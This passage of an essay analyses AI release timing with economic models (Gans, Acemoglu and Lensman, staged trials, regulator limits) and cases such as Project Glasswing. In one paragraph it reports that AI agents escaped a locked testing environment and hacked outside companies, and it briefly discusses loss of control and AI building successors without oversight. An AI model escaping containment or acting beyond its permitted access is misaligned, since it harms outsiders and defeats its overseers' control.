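The example is also somewhat circular, because some of what OpenAI learned is about a problem that its own product made possible. This knowledge has value if it leads to better decisions about which accounts to ban and which safeguards to build into the next model. That value would have to exceed the harm that the operators did in the meantime, and nobody seems to have estimated either. OpenAI could reply that the operators would have used another company's model, as "Stop News" did for its videos. If so, holding ChatGPT back would have prevented less harm than it seems, and OpenAI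 would have known less about it.

### Gans's two-period model

Gans built a small mathematical model to show when learning about harm justifies faster adoption of AI. In it, a planner acting for society as a whole chooses how widely people adopt the technology. A developer deciding how widely to release an AI model faces a similar problem if it counts everyone's losses as its own.

In each of two periods, the planner chooses a share of full adoption between 0 and 1, written *x*₁ for the first period and *x*₂ for the second. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If the AI is harmful, full adoption also does damage *d* per period, and *d* is larger than *b*, so the planner would not adopt an AI known to be harmful. A smaller share scales both amounts down. At the start, the planner thinks the AI is harmful with probability *µ*. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much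 a gain in the second period is worth compared with the same gain in the first.

The important assumption concerns news. If the AI is harmful, the planner receives a signal of harm before the second period with a probability equal to *x*₁, the share already adopted. Release to a third of users, and the chance of discovering a harmful AI is one in three. A harmless AI never produces a signal, so a signal is proof of harm. Without one, the planner becomes more confident, and by Bayes' theorem the probability of harm falls to

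*µ*(1 − *x*₁) / (1 − *µx*₁)

For example, if the prior probability is 0.25 and the model is released to half of users, silence lowers the probability to about 0.14. After a full release, silence lowers it to zero.

Suppose that *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and *δ* is 0.9. If the planner could learn nothing, a full release would be worth *b* − *µd*, or 1 − 4*µ*, in each period. It would be worthwhile as long as the chance of harm was below 0.25.

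#### When the planner can reverse the release

With learning, and with the freedom to withdraw the AI after a bad signal, a full release in the first period is worth

(*b* − *µd*) + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b*

The first term is the average return from the release while the planner is still learning whether the AI is harmful. The second is the benefit of continuing if the AI turns out to be harmless. If it turns out to be harmful, the planner withdraws it and gets nothing in the second period. If the chance of harm is 0.3, the first period loses 0.2 on average and the second adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, for a total of 0.43. This is the same calculation as for the two sites that always match.

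The total is zero when *µ* equals (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), which is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. Learning therefore raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 0.25 to 0.39. Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator of this formula, which would put the limit at 0.61. This must be an error, because his payoff function gives a loss of 0.55 when the chance of harm is 0.5, which is below that limit.

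A small release does badly under these assumptions. If the chance of harm is 0.35, a full release is worth 0.185, but a release to fewer than about two thirds of users has a negative expected value. If fewer than 38% of users have the AI, the absence of a signal doesn't reassure the planner enough to continue, so the release risks harm without changing any decision. This result depends on the assumption that each additional user adds equally to the chance of a signal. If the first few thousand users revealed most of what there was to find, a small release would look much better.

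#### When the planner cannot

Now suppose that adoption is irreversible: whatever share has the AI in the first period keeps it in the second. After a bad signal, the planner can only refuse to expand. If silence would persuade the planner to release to everyone else, the plan is worth

(*x*₁ + *δ*)(*b* − *µd*) + *δµx*₁(1 − *x*₁)(*d* − *b*)

The first part is the value of releasing to a share now and to everyone later without learning anything, and the second is the gain from learning. The planner gains from learning only if the AI is harmful (*µ*), the signal arrives (*x*₁) and some people are still without the AI and can be protected (1 − *x*₁). Each unit of adoption that the planner then prevents saves *d* − *b*. The product *x*₁(1 − *x*₁) is largest when *x*₁ is one half, because the signal is unlikely to arrive after a very small release and few people are left to protect after a very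 large one.

The best share is therefore one half, adjusted up or down according to whether the release looks good in its own right:

*x*₁ = 1/2 + (*b* − *µd*) / (2*δµ*(*d* − *b*))

At a chance of harm of 0.25, the release breaks even on its own and the best share is exactly one half. Full release is best only below about 0.15. Above 0.25 the best share shrinks slowly, to 41% at a chance of harm of about 0.286. There the whole plan becomes worth less than nothing, and the best share drops straight to zero. (The draft has slips in this part too. Its printed formula puts the cut-off at 0.33.)

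The table gives the best first-period release at five levels of risk, with the expected value of the plan.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Everyone (1.14) | Everyone (1.41) | Everyone (1.14) |
| 0.20 | Everyone (0.38) | Everyone (0.92) | 69% (0.43) |
| 0.25 | Indifferent (0) | Everyone (0.68) | Half (0.17) |
| 0.35 | Nobody (0) | Everyone (0.19) | Nobody (0) |
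| 0.45 | Nobody (0) | Nobody (0) | Nobody (0) |

When a release is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner release the AI less widely and a pessimistic planner release it more widely. If the chance of harm is 0.20, a planner who can't learn anything releases to everyone, while one who can learn withholds the AI from 31% in case it proves harmful. At 0.27, a planner who can't learn releases to nobody, while one who can learn releases to slightly under half. At 0.35, the decision depends entirely on whether the planner can withdraw the AI after release.

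The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, keeps the main conclusion that learning from real-world adoption generally favours going faster, and more so if adoption is reversible. In a separate commentary, Gans (2024) urges governments to look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible by changing institutions and infrastructure. Gans acknowledges that the argument for speed no longer holds if time or laboratory research would reveal the harm anyway.

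His paper also implies that when a release is reversible, learning about harm is worth more the greater the possible harm. If the chance of harm is 0.20, being able to learn adds 0.54 to the value of a release when *d* is 4, but only 0.18 when safeguards reduce *d* to 2. Safeguards make the release itself more attractive, but a company that says its safeguards already keep the damage small has less reason to say that it must release the model to learn about the damage.

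### Two periods and ordinary harms

The results are sensitive to how long the benefits last. If a harmless AI brought a benefit of 1 in every later period forever, those future benefits, discounted at the same rate, would be worth 9 today. A reversible release would then be worthwhile up to a chance of harm of 10/13, or about 0.77. A two-period model could therefore considerably understate the case for finding out early. The calculation still assumes that the only harm from finding out is one period of damage.

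That assumption is reasonable for the harms Gans focuses on, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he says have recent precedents. It is much less reasonable for a catastrophe. If *d* is 1,000 instead of 4, the limit falls to about 1% even if the benefits last forever. And if the damage prevents the planner from choosing again, there is no second period, so the second term of the formula drops out.

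Altman's "ship product and learn" was about this kind of risk, the long-term danger from extremely capable AI. The reader who quotes it under *OpenAI 10 Reflections* calls it partly right, because people solve problems well when they get frequent feedback, but points out that nobody can learn from having destroyed the world. Altman could answer that early releases of weaker models provide feedback while the stakes are still low. That answer is sensible if the dangerous problems appear in a mild form first, which brings the argument back to whether progress is continuous. Mowshowitz guesses that iterative deployment has been good for safety so far, on balance, but doubts that developers can make superhuman systems safe mainly by reacting to the problems of present ones.

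### Silence as good news

In Gans's model, every period without a signal of harm makes the planner more confident, and after a full release the lack of a signal is conclusive. Real harms can be slower or better hidden than those in the model. Antoniuk reports that the earliest article OpenAI traced to the invented Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months before the company announced the ban. If the operators were already using ChatGPT then, anyone reassured by the lack of news during those months was mistaken. A gradual loss of skill or motivation among students could take longer to notice and would be hard to attribute to one AI model.

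Suppose instead that a full, reversible release reveals a harmful AI by the second period only half the time. The planner would then continue with some harmful systems because no signal had arrived, and the highest acceptable chance of harm would fall from 0.39 to 0.30. If a release never revealed harm in time, that limit would be 0.25, the same as with no learning.

At a 0.35 chance of harm, a planner who doesn't realise that the signal is weak expects a full release to gain 0.19, when its true expected value is a loss of 0.29. The chance of noticing harm depends on monitoring as well as on the number of users, so a developer can improve it. OpenAI found the two influence operations because its staff were looking for such activity. A company that releases a model widely without monitoring it learns little from seeing no harm.

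### The companies' interest in the argument

The companies that argue for learning by release also earn money from releasing. Mowshowitz thinks the main effects of ChatGPT's release had little to do with what OpenAI learned about safety. The release set off a surge of interest and spending on AI, brought OpenAI far more capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Gans reaches a version of it from the point of view of society as a whole, using a model that includes no company. But the argument deserves some extra checking because it always supports what these companies would want to do anyway.

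Gans's planner counts all the damage from a release, but a company may count only the part it bears. Suppose a developer receives the whole benefit of a release but bears half the damage. With the same numbers and a 0.5 chance of harm, it expects to gain 0.45 from a reversible release, while the expected loss to society as a whole is 0.55. A developer that bears less than a quarter of the damage profits even from a model it knows to be harmful, so it has no financial reason to withdraw the model after a bad signal. Gans cites work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that private incentives to learn about AI harms are generally weaker than social ones.

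How a company responds to bad news is therefore better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives for a release. The October report shows only that OpenAI acts on what it learns when it has almost nothing to lose, as when it bans a few propagandists. OpenAI gave stronger evidence in 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that ordinary customers were using. A developer could make its case still more convincing by stating before a release which results would lead it to withdraw the model or delay the next one.

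## The case for waiting until more is known

An oil operator with a lease is usually unsure about both the rock and the price of oil. He can find out what happens to the price just by waiting, but he will learn little about the rock until somebody drills.

Suppose a well costs 70 (in thousands of dollars, as before) and the site certainly has oil, worth 80 at today's price. In a year the oil will be worth either 120 or 40, with even odds. Drilling now earns 10. If the driller waits, he will drill only if the price has risen, so he has an even chance of earning 50. Even if he values next year's money at 10% less than today's, waiting is worth 22.5. The extra 12.5 is the option value of waiting, the gain from keeping the choice open until he knows more. This gain grows as the future price becomes more uncertain. If the oil will be worth either 140 or 20, waiting is worth 31.5, while drilling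 now still earns 10.

Now suppose that the price is fixed, but he is unsure whether the rock holds oil worth 120 or 40. Drilling now has an expected value of 10, as before. But he can find out what the rock holds only by drilling, so he will know no more next year than he does today. Waiting is therefore worth only 9, and he should drill now. The odds and payoffs are the same as in the first case, but there he could learn the price without drilling.

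### How Texas oil firms waited

Kellogg (2010), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested whether oil firms hold back from drilling when the oil price becomes harder to predict. He studied 1,150 wells that 453 firms drilled in Texas between 1993 and 2003, along with 6,637 fields where nobody drilled. He estimated how much the price was likely to move from the prices of options on oil futures, which cost more when traders expect bigger swings.

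Kellogg studied only infill wells, which firms drill late in a field's life to reach pockets of oil that older wells missed. He left out exploratory wells, partly because a successful one creates new places to drill. He also limited the study to fields with a single operator, where no firm could learn from a neighbour's well. The study therefore concentrates on uncertainty about the oil price.

When expected volatility rose by one percentage point, a firm became 3.1% less likely to drill a given site. On a scale where 0 means ignoring volatility and 1 means responding exactly as a firm with perfect timing would, Kellogg's main estimate of the firms' response was 1.04. At least half of the firms drilled only one well in the period. Kellogg doubts that they solved any equations, but they may have had rules of thumb that worked about as well. They had good reason to use such rules, since in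 one of his examples a firm that drills at once in a volatile market expects to make about $97,000 from a site that is worth $148,000 if the firm times the well properly.

Much of this evidence comes from one episode around July 1998, when volatility rose, drilling fell, and both changes lasted. When Kellogg allowed for a separate break at that date, the simple link between volatility and drilling was no longer statistically significant, and his fuller model could not rule out a response of only 0.42. He looked for other explanations, such as a shortage of engineers, and found little support for them. The published version, *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg 2014), still concludes that firms responded about as much as they should have.

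Kellogg assumes that firms expect to learn more about the oil price by waiting, but not about the rock at a site, because their estimates of the rock change when someone re-examines old data, pays for a survey or drills nearby. The case for delaying the release of an AI model is strong if waiting alone would reveal more about its dangers, and much weaker if someone has to investigate them.

### A disaster that may or may not be coming

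*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that the dangers of a new technology are like the price of oil, in that society learns about them as time passes, however few people use the technology.

The economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time and damages every sector that uses the technology. The more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage. Some of these sectors can go back to the old technology, but others can't. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

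As in Gans's model, a planner decides for society as a whole and grows more confident with each year that passes without a disaster. The planner switches a sector to the new technology when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with it. With the simplification that Acemoglu and Lensman use in their numerical example, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *µλs* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*₀) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*₁)]

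*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technology, which improve at rates *g*₁ and *g*₀. *µ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, and *λ* is its chance of arriving in a given year if it is. *s* is the chance of being stuck, *D* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and *r* is the discount rate. The bracket is a stuck sector's total loss from then on, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

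In the example, the planner initially puts the probability of disaster at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and a sector using the technology at that point has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies the formula to two cases, in which the new technology improves by 2.6% or 3.8% a year.

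| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors using the new technology (2.6% growth) | Sectors using the new technology (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption is gradual because a planner who switched every sector at once would leave half of them stuck if the disaster came. The sectors with the least to lose go first. Adoption then speeds up because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of disaster. Once that probability is low, it halves roughly every 14 years, and each time it halves, the planner can accept switching sectors with about twice as much net damage at stake. This pattern depends on how the sectors differ. If they differed in how much they gained from the technology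 instead of how much damage they risked, learning would make it better to start quickly and slow down later.

Surprisingly, the faster-improving technology takes longer to spread. Its adoption starts sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But after year 22 or so, its adoption falls behind that of the slower-improving technology. A stuck sector suffers damage every year, and the damage grows as the technology improves. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of all future damage is about 71 times today's net damage if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it improves by 3.8%. Waiting a year gives up only one year's gain in either case. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, since the planner would eventually want to use the technology there even after a disaster.

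The decades in the table come largely from the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years to appear, so they shouldn't be taken as a forecast. If it took two years on average, then under the same formula every sector would be using the slower-improving technology after about 12 years instead of 43.

#### Why firms move too fast, and which rules help

A private firm counts only the damage it bears, so it switches too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the damage: if society loses four times output, the firm loses twice output. By the same formula, every sector would have switched after about 31 years instead of 43 at the slower growth rate, and after about 40 instead of 59 at the faster one.

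Firms may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct both problems, but the regulator would need to know the damage in each sector. A single tax on all sectors slows everyone down but cannot change the order, so it works fully only if the sectors that are most dangerous for society are also the most dangerous for their own firms. A regulator can change the order by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to choose. Some version of that rule always improves on having no regulation, and combining it with a tax works better than either alone.

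These rules control who uses a technology. They are harder to apply to the release of a frontier model because one release makes the model available to schools, banks and social media companies at the same time, unless the developer or a regulator restricts what each may do with it.

### Where Gans disagrees

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay, while Gans generally favours speed. Their models differ in several details, but the disagreement comes from one assumption about how people learn of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they learn of it over time, whether or not anyone uses the AI, while Gans assumes that they learn of it only through use, and sooner when more people use it. Gans calls the first kind of learning "lab learning" and examines its effect in his own model.

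The table compares the two assumptions, using the same numbers as before (a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9). In the last column, research is certain to reveal any harm by the second period. Each figure in brackets is the expected value of the best plan.

| Chance of harm | Can the planner withdraw the AI? | News comes only from release | News comes without release |
|---|---|---|---|
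| 0.20 | Yes | Release to everyone (0.92) | Release to everyone (0.92) |
| 0.20 | No | Release to 69% (0.43) | Wait (0.72) |
| 0.35 | Yes | Release to everyone (0.19) | Wait (0.59) |
| 0.35 | No | Never release (0) | Wait (0.59) |

In the first row, the release is worthwhile in its own right and the planner can undo it, so the source of the news doesn't matter. In the second and third rows, the source of the news determines whether to release now or wait. In the last row, the planner holds the AI back under either assumption, but only a planner who expects news while waiting might release it later.

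Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose their assumption for simplicity, and that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible if a few people are using the technology. It is harder to accept in their example, where no sector uses the slower-improving technology for the first 18 years and the planner's probability of disaster still falls from 20% to 9%. Something other than use would have to explain that fall. They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, and leave experiments in a few sectors for future work. Gans accepts that better lab research could be the cheapest way to learn.

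### Which dangers appear without a release

Developers do find some of the most serious dangers of AI before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Neither discovery required customers, although these cases don't show how much such tests miss. The second case also shows that a model can harm outsiders while only its developer is using it, so holding back a release does not prevent all such harm.

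The risk of losing control of a much more capable model also favors waiting, though for a different reason. Researchers can study warning signs in weaker models, and if the loss would be permanent, nobody could use what the release had taught them. Both points favor waiting even if research reveals only part of the danger.

The effects on society that concern Gans are more like the rock in an oil field, which a company learns about mainly by drilling. A developer that held a model back for a year would probably learn little about how it affects schools, unless another company released something similar in the meantime.

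Developers can only partly assess the risk of deliberate misuse before release, since they can test what a model can do for attackers but not how attackers will use it. A developer can therefore have reasons both to wait and to release the same model. If the dangers that research can reveal are also the largest and hardest to undo, it makes sense to investigate them first.

### Using the time

Opponents of delay usually argue that waiting gives up the benefits of AI and teaches nothing by itself. The Texas operators only had to watch the oil price while they waited, but the dangers of an unreleased AI model become known only if somebody does the research.

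Gans's model shows how effective that research must be. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.20, the release is irreversible and using the AI reveals nothing in time. Releasing to everyone is then worth 0.38. Waiting without research is worth 0.18, because the planner later releases the same AI knowing no more about it. Waiting is better only if research has at least a 37% chance of revealing the harm before the next decision.

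Companies deciding whether to adopt AI face a similar problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this decision. In the model, a company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own organisation.

A developer can use the time spent waiting to make the model safer, whereas a driller cannot add oil to a site by waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026; not to be confused with Joshua Gans), calculates how productive safety research would have to be for this to work. Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, and include a 75% chance of catastrophe if a leading company develops AI at full speed over the 18 months he studies.

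Li Gan imagines a regulator that wants to keep the risk to roughly 1% a month without delaying development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. Without protection, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to it. That fits within the 30 months allowed, but if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

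He finds that the company can do well by doing safety research first and then carrying out its original development plan. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the plan with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. One version of this plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures depend on a productivity that, as Li Gan says, nobody has measured.

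He also separates the danger of having a model in the world, which builds up every month, from the danger of developing a stronger one. A pause stops only the second. A company that holds back a release but keeps using the model internally still faces part of the first danger, and if it keeps training stronger models, it faces the second as well.

### Who wants to wait

In 2023 an open letter called for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A later statement, which had more than 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Under that ban, scientists would have to reach consensus before anyone built a superintelligent system, let alone released one.

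In 2026 some of the strongest calls to slow or pause AI development came from AI companies and their staff. In June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. Other major developers backed him, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training.

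Most of these proposals would slow the development of models, because their supporters worry about dangers that could appear before any release. The US government instead intervened in releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of what officials found it could do.

Companies can have commercial reasons for wanting a delay as well as a release. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before its June announcement. The timing is a reason to check the company's argument, but it is weak evidence of whether the argument is right.

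The main objections are practical. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Technology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected to Hendrycks's proposal, saying that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

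Competition can also remove a company's own reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally. Each company compares the value of going first with the value of following. Its loss from a catastrophe would be the same either way, so that loss doesn't affect when it moves, however large it is. A company may therefore want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone.

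In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes this pressure and makes a more limited request. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, so that governments and companies have "the option to buy time" if they need it.

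## The case for releasing to a few users first

An oil operator has to drill a whole well to learn what is down there. He can sell shares in it to limit his own loss, but somebody still has to pay for all of it. An AI developer has more choice, because it can give a model to fifty companies or to fifty million people. It can start with a limited release, which goes to a chosen group before any general release. The hope is that a limited release will reveal most of what a full one would, while exposing far fewer people to harm.

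The case for releasing to a few users first depends on how much those users reveal. In Gans's model, a release to a tenth of users has a tenth of the chance of revealing harm, so getting most of the information requires accepting most of the exposure. A limited release looks much better if the early users reveal more than their share of the information.

### How many users a trial needs

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that they do. Their model has two periods, like Gans's, and in the first the developer can try out its AI on a limited group, which they call beta testing. The chance that a trial with *n* users produces useful information is

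(*n*/*κ*)^*α*

Here *κ* is the number of users at which the developer is certain to learn something, and *α*, which is less than 1, determines how much of the learning comes early. If *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is 0.5, the developer has a 10% chance of learning something from a trial with 100 users and a 50% chance with 2,500. If *α* is 0.1, the chance with 100 users is 63%.

When the expected benefit of a release exceeds the expected harm, the best plan is to release to everyone at once, which brings both the benefit and the information. Otherwise the best plan is a trial with

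*n* = *κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

users, up to a maximum of *κ*. *N* is the whole population. *Λ* compares what the information is worth with what it costs: it is the expected later gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss from giving the AI to one more person now.

The table applies this to the numbers used earlier for Gans's model (a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9). It assumes that a planner who counts everyone's losses can withdraw the AI, and that any information shows conclusively whether the AI is harmful. The figures in brackets are the plans' expected values.

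| Chance of harm | Learning in proportion to users | A quarter of users give half the chance of learning | 1% of users reveal everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Everyone (0.92) | Everyone (0.92) | Everyone (0.92) |
| 0.35 | Everyone (0.19) | 53% (0.21) | 1% (0.58) |
| 0.45 | Nobody (0) | 10% (0.08) | 1% (0.49) |
| 0.60 | Nobody (0) | 2% (0.02) | 1% (0.35) |

If a trial with 1% of users reveals everything, it is worth running even when the chance of harm is as high as 97%. It is also worth running if those users will keep the AI whatever happens. With a 35% chance of harm, this irreversible trial is worth 0.57, but an irreversible release of any size would lose money if learning were proportional to the number of users.

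Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible releases as having no second period, so a regulator can only allow or forbid them. That seems too strict, since a regulator who cannot take the AI back from the trial users can still protect everyone else. Their assumption would be right if releasing a model to a few people amounted to releasing it to everyone, for example because one of them was likely to leak it.

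Two assumptions may make trials look better than they are. The model assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which is reasonable for something like weaker learning in schools but not for a cyberattack, where one user may be enough. It also leaves out any loss that a trial causes regardless of its size. If giving the AI to even a small group carried an expected loss of 0.5, the trial worth 0.49 in the table would not be worth running. Nobody seems to have measured *α* or *κ* for a real AI model, and they probably vary a great deal between kinds of harm.

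### Why taxes fail

A developer that bears only part of the harm will choose a different trial from the one that is best for society. In the column of the table where a quarter of users give half the chance of learning, society does best with a trial on 10% of users when the chance of harm is 0.45. A developer that bears half the damage expects to profit from a full release, so it skips the trial. When the chance of harm is 0.60, the developer does run a trial, but on 81% of users instead of the 2% that is best for society. In this version of the paper, developers run too few trials and make them too large.

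Economists usually want to correct this sort of problem by making the company pay for the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society, as they assume developers often are. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of harm at 0.45 and the developer puts it at 0.20. Even if the developer knows it will have to pay for all the damage afterwards, it still expects to gain 0.2 in the first period from releasing to everyone, so it does.

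The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the damage. The developer would then hold a trial, but with 20% of users instead of 10%, because it is confident of a good result and so values the trial more than the regulator does. A further tax could correct for that if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. But it doesn't know, and if it asks, developers have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic so that they pay less.

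Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control the number of users directly, in two decisions. Before the release, the regulator either lets the developer release to everyone or requires a trial with a maximum number of users. After the trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow a general release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will always release to as many users as the trial allows.

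In the model, this rule produces the best outcome for society, but only because the model uses the regulator's beliefs to value outcomes. If the developer in the example is right and the chance of harm is 0.20, a full release would be worth 0.92. The trial on 10% of users would be worth 0.24, because most trials of that size produce no information and the regulator then keeps the AI off the market. The case for the rule is strongest where regulators have good reason to think they judge the risk better than developers do, or where too much optimism would do much more harm than too much caution.

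### Limits that move with the evidence

That model also assumes that the trial's results are public. In practice, the developer usually runs the trial and may be the only one to see the results. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do when it cannot see what a developer is learning, or whether the developer is learning anything.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer gradually expands some activity, such as training larger models or releasing them to more people. It learns as it goes and cannot undo what it has done. It always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case, however the developer learns.

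Under the rule they find, the developer pays a fixed fee to begin and nothing more up to a set limit, where it must stop however confident it has become. Below the limit, it is free to respond to what it learns. If the news is bad enough to make such an eager developer stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The hard stop guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, knowing the same things, would not be. In the running example, ignoring the value of further learning, a general release benefits society if the chance of harm is below 0.25. It benefits a developer that bears half the damage if the chance is below 0.5. If a trial without a disaster lowers the estimate from 0.55 to 0.40, the developer will want to go ahead, but a general release would still be too risky for society. Without the hard stop,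 a long run without a disaster can lead the developer to keep going further, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the possible loss to society then has no upper bound.

A fixed limit would eventually hold back a safe technology, so the proposed limit moves as the regulator learns. It should respond only to changes in the regulator's beliefs, not the developer's, so a regulator without its own testers would have little basis for moving it. Even a moving limit will sometimes stop a developer that has excellent reasons to continue, because the regulator cannot tell those reasons from poorly supported optimism. Planning for the worst case means accepting such stops, and a regulator that knew more about how developers learn could reasonably choose a looser rule.

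### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this release as an example of the kind of trial they had in mind, and say that when they first presented their paper, people found the idea implausible.

Anthropic gave a different main reason in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wanted defenders to use the model to fix important software before attackers had anything similar. The company said the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that other companies would soon have models like it. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

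There were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. At first, partners had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic later let them publish the flaws they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

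Some people suspected that the caution was partly marketing. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build interest in it, but thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. Willison cited a test in which Anthropic's previous model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Programmers who maintain widely used free software also said they were getting a sudden flood of AI-written bug reports, many of them good.

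An update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. The most useful lesson was that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which is free for anyone to use and modify, and it knew of patches for only 75. It expected more patches soon and thought it had missed some existing ones, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

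It is less clear that anyone needed a limited release to learn this. The open-source figures come from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 projects, so they result from internal use, meaning use of a model by the developer's staff and systems before release. The partners' findings are mostly about their own software. They helped to show what the model could do, but provided little evidence about whether the public could use it safely.

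### From partners to the public

To learn about that, Anthropic used a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it released to the general public a week or so after announcing Glasswing. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing its hacking abilities in particular. The release included new safeguards that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic said that learning from their real-world use would help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos.

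This was a sensible way to divide the risk. A few trusted organisations had the dangerous model, while a great many people used a weaker model with the safeguards, which could do less damage if the safeguards failed. A driller might likewise try out new equipment on a shallow well. But attackers have less to gain from breaking a weaker model's safeguards, so they may not have tried as hard.

On June 2 Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and each had to meet its security requirements. The company also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

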